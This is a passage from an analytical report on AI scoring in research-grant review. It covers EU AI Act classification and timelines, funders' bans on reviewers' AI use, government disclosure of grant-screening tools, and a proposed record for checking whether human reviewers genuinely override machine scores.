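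These duties mostly concern what overseers are able to do, so a system could meet them even if nobody ever overrode it. Awareness may not help much, since the Spanish reviewers knew a flag might influence them and still said they could not approach a flagged proposal neutrally. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and even there it allows exceptions.

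The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. None of the entries reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* mentions research grants, though three come close. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, help to show how far each of the three extends.

| Entry in the list | Why it might cover a funder's score | Why it might not |
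|---|---|---|
| Access to education | The draft includes a tool that decides who qualifies for a scholarship on financial grounds | Few research grants determine whether someone can enrol, though a doctoral fellowship might |
| Recruitment or selection of people | A fellowship model may rate a person's record for what amounts to a job | The draft excludes tools that judge a tender or proposal instead of the person behind it |
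| Essential public assistance benefits | A public body decides who receives money | The draft describes support that people typically depend on, such as unemployment or housing benefit |

If the Commission's reasoning about tenders also applies to grants, a model that scores only the text of a project proposal is probably not high-risk, while one that ranks fellowship candidates by their CVs probably is. Many real systems would be hard to classify. A project's feasibility depends partly on who will carry it out, so a model that scores feasibility may also be evaluating the applicant. Removing the section on the team, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does, makes it easier to argue that the model evaluates only the proposal.

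Under the Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that classification. A funder therefore cannot take a system off the high-risk list by adding a reviewer. Under the GDPR, by contrast, whether Article 22 applies can depend on how heavily people rely on a score.

The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. In the draft's examples from university admissions, software that sorts files and finds duplicate applications is exempt, and so is a tool that looks for unusual patterns in a committee's past decisions. A funder's parallel run on closed competitions might be exempt on the same grounds. But in recruitment, the draft treats a suitability score that shapes a shortlist as high-risk even if recruiters can override it.

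The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July. They will apply to the uses listed in the annex from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The datalawgy newsletter's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Until December 2027, a funder's scoring system is therefore subject to the GDPR but not to Article 14.

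The amendment also makes it easier to test systems that are not on the high-risk list. Organisations may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in these systems. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences. A funder could use the same provision to check whether its model flags applicants from a minority more often than other applicants, and whether reviewers reverse those flags equally often for both groups.

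### Bans on reviewers' own tools

Funders' own rules on AI mostly concern software that reviewers choose themselves. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health told its reviewers not to use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council issued a similar ban that year, and in September 2023 UKRI and other British funders told reviewers not to put confidential applications into generative AI tools.

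Such bans were still common in March 2026, when DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, brought together more than 40 representatives of funders. Most of their organisations explicitly forbade reviewers to enter any part of an application into an AI system. Most also prohibited AI in scientific triage, the early sorting of applications by merit. Some, including Germany's main research funder, the DFG, were considering guidance on how reviewers could safely enter application material into AI systems.

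A ban on reviewers using their own tools does not cover a score that the funder supplies, so a separate rule is needed on whether and when reviewers may see one. Funders told DORA that they worried mainly about confidentiality and intellectual property, because a reviewer who pastes an application into a commercial chatbot loses control of the text. A funder that runs a model on its own computers avoids that problem.

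The bans still matter for human review of scores. Suppose a reviewer secretly asks a chatbot for a rating and enters it as her own, and it matches the score from the funder's model. The funder would record this as independent agreement between a person and a machine, although two similar models may have produced both numbers. According to DORA, funders rely largely on trust to enforce their rules. Disclosure is also becoming harder to define as ordinary office software gains AI features.

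### What governments disclose

US agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and in April 2026 the White House budget office released data on roughly 3,600 of them. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* describes one of these uses, at the Department of Labor, where AI checks grant documents for anomalies, delays and compliance problems. According to a document FedScoop obtained through a records request, the findings are "advisory" and people make all decisions. This establishes who is supposed to decide, but to learn whether staff ever rejected a finding, an outsider would need to know how many findings there were and what staff did about each.

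An inventory can also omit a tool. In October 2026, Neil Chaudhry, the Department of Transportation's senior adviser for AI, said that the department used AI to investigate the lead researchers of shortlisted grant applications. According to The Vanguard USA, citing a Nextgov/FCW report, the tool looks for links to Chinese Communist Party leaders or Russian oligarchs, including links through several layers of investors. The tool did not appear in the department's latest inventory, and the department did not respond to Nextgov's questions in time for publication.

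The tool may be missing from the inventory for an innocent reason, such as coming into use after the department compiled it. But applicants could not have learned about the tool from the inventory. Chaudhry did not name the supplier or the model, or say how many grants the department had checked. He said that the screening looks for questionable funding and does not rely on skin colour or nationality. To test that claim, an outsider would need to know how often the tool flagged researchers from different backgrounds and how often staff cleared them.

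Staff could correct some mistakes, such as mistaking a researcher for someone with the same name, but only if the tool shows them the evidence behind a flag.

The White House budget office is exploring a tool with a wider reach. At a congressional hearing reported by FedScoop, Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez asked the office's director, Russell Vought, whether it was building AI to flag grants that conflict with the administration's agenda. Vought said the office was working on technology, including AI, to get a broader view of what the government was doing. He said agencies would use the tool together with his office, and that it would not replace the officials who make the decisions. He thought the government had not yet awarded a contract for it, and said no such tool had flagged any grants so far.

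His assurance resembles the government's defence in the case of the cancelled humanities grants, where officials also had the formal power to disagree with ChatGPT. An agency official may find it hard to reject a flag that the office overseeing her agency's budget helped produce. If the tool goes into use, the number of flags that agencies rejected, and how many of those grants continued, would be better evidence than a statement that people decide.

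The template for the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers how a tool fits into a decision, how often the public body uses it, how people review its output and how someone can appeal. But a body can complete the template by describing its procedure, without reporting how often staff rejected the tool's output.

Reviewer matching needs similar disclosure, because the choice of reviewer affects a proposal's chances. One funder at the DORA meetings reported promising results from machine learning that assigns applications to assessors while managing conflicts of interest. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a comparable tool that only recommends who should handle a benefits application falls outside the high-risk category for benefits. A funder could still record which reviewers the software suggested, which ones staff chose and the ratings that followed.

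### A record of each decision

In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU noted that an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles. A funder that wants to show its reviewers influenced the outcome needs at least six pieces of information about each decision.

| Field | What it helps to show | Closest example among funders and trials |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement, before the score | Whether the reviewer already agreed with the machine | SNSF collects votes before it calculates the ranking; ANVUR records scores before reviewers confer, but after they can see citation data |
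| Score, with the model's version and the time of display | What the reviewer saw, and when | The "la Caixa" Foundation has published how many proposals its models flagged |
| Final decision | Whether the reviewer overrode the machine | The foundation has also published how many flagged proposals its reviewers rescued |
| Reason | What the reviewer relied on | MIT Solve published how often staff found fault with its tool's reasons, but not the reasons behind each staff decision |
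| Time spent | Whether the reviewer could have read the proposal | The 2024 MIT Solve trial measured time as part of an experiment |
| Later outcome | Whether the override helped | The "la Caixa" Foundation followed rescued proposals, and in 2022 also those it would have rejected |

None of these bodies' published accounts covers all six fields for decisions in a live competition. The "la Caixa" Foundation comes closest, but its figures cover only what happens after reviewers learn about the flag. The public also knows a good deal about individual decisions in the humanities case, because a lawsuit forced the government to hand over its files.

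The first judgement makes the largest difference. Suppose a model flags 100 proposals for rejection, and reviewers rate them before learning this. They would reject 55 and keep 45. After seeing the flags, they change 28 of the 45 to reject and 3 of the 55 to keep, so they finally reject 80 and keep 20.

A funder that recorded only final decisions would report that its reviewers overrode the machine in 20% of cases. The fuller record shows that reviewers had already agreed with the machine on 55 proposals before they saw its flags, and that they changed 31 decisions afterwards, nearly all to match the machine's. It also identifies the 28 proposals that reviewers would have kept without the flags. The funder could send half of these to full review. If many turned out to be fundable, it should stop showing reviewers the flag, or treat their first judgement as final.

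Some of the 31 changes might have happened anyway, because people change their minds on a second reading. The funder can estimate how many by hiding the flag in a random share of cases and still asking for a second rating. It should also ask for reasons with the first rating, since reasons written afterwards may result from the score, as in the experiment with invented scores.

Review time is harder to interpret. A long check proves little, because a file can stay open on a screen unread, but a very short one is more informative. A reviewer who confirms 60 flags in half an hour has spent an average of 30 seconds on each and cannot have read the proposals. The record should also mark which rejected proposals the funder audited at random, since the others have no later outcome.

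Recording how often reviewers override an algorithm's recommendations could change how often they do so. Reviewers who know that the funder counts overrides may reject a few recommendations to look independent, or accept them all if only disagreement requires a written reason. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove that incentive, but reviewers would have to write more. Funders also have a motive to keep poor records, since a rejected applicant could use a detailed one in court.

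Publishing every entry would expose applicants and perhaps reviewers, especially in panels that discuss only a dozen proposals. A funder could instead publish totals for each round and let outside researchers analyse the individual records in a secure system, as UKRI did with past applications for the test of six language models. The totals should include how often reviewers changed their first judgement and in which direction.
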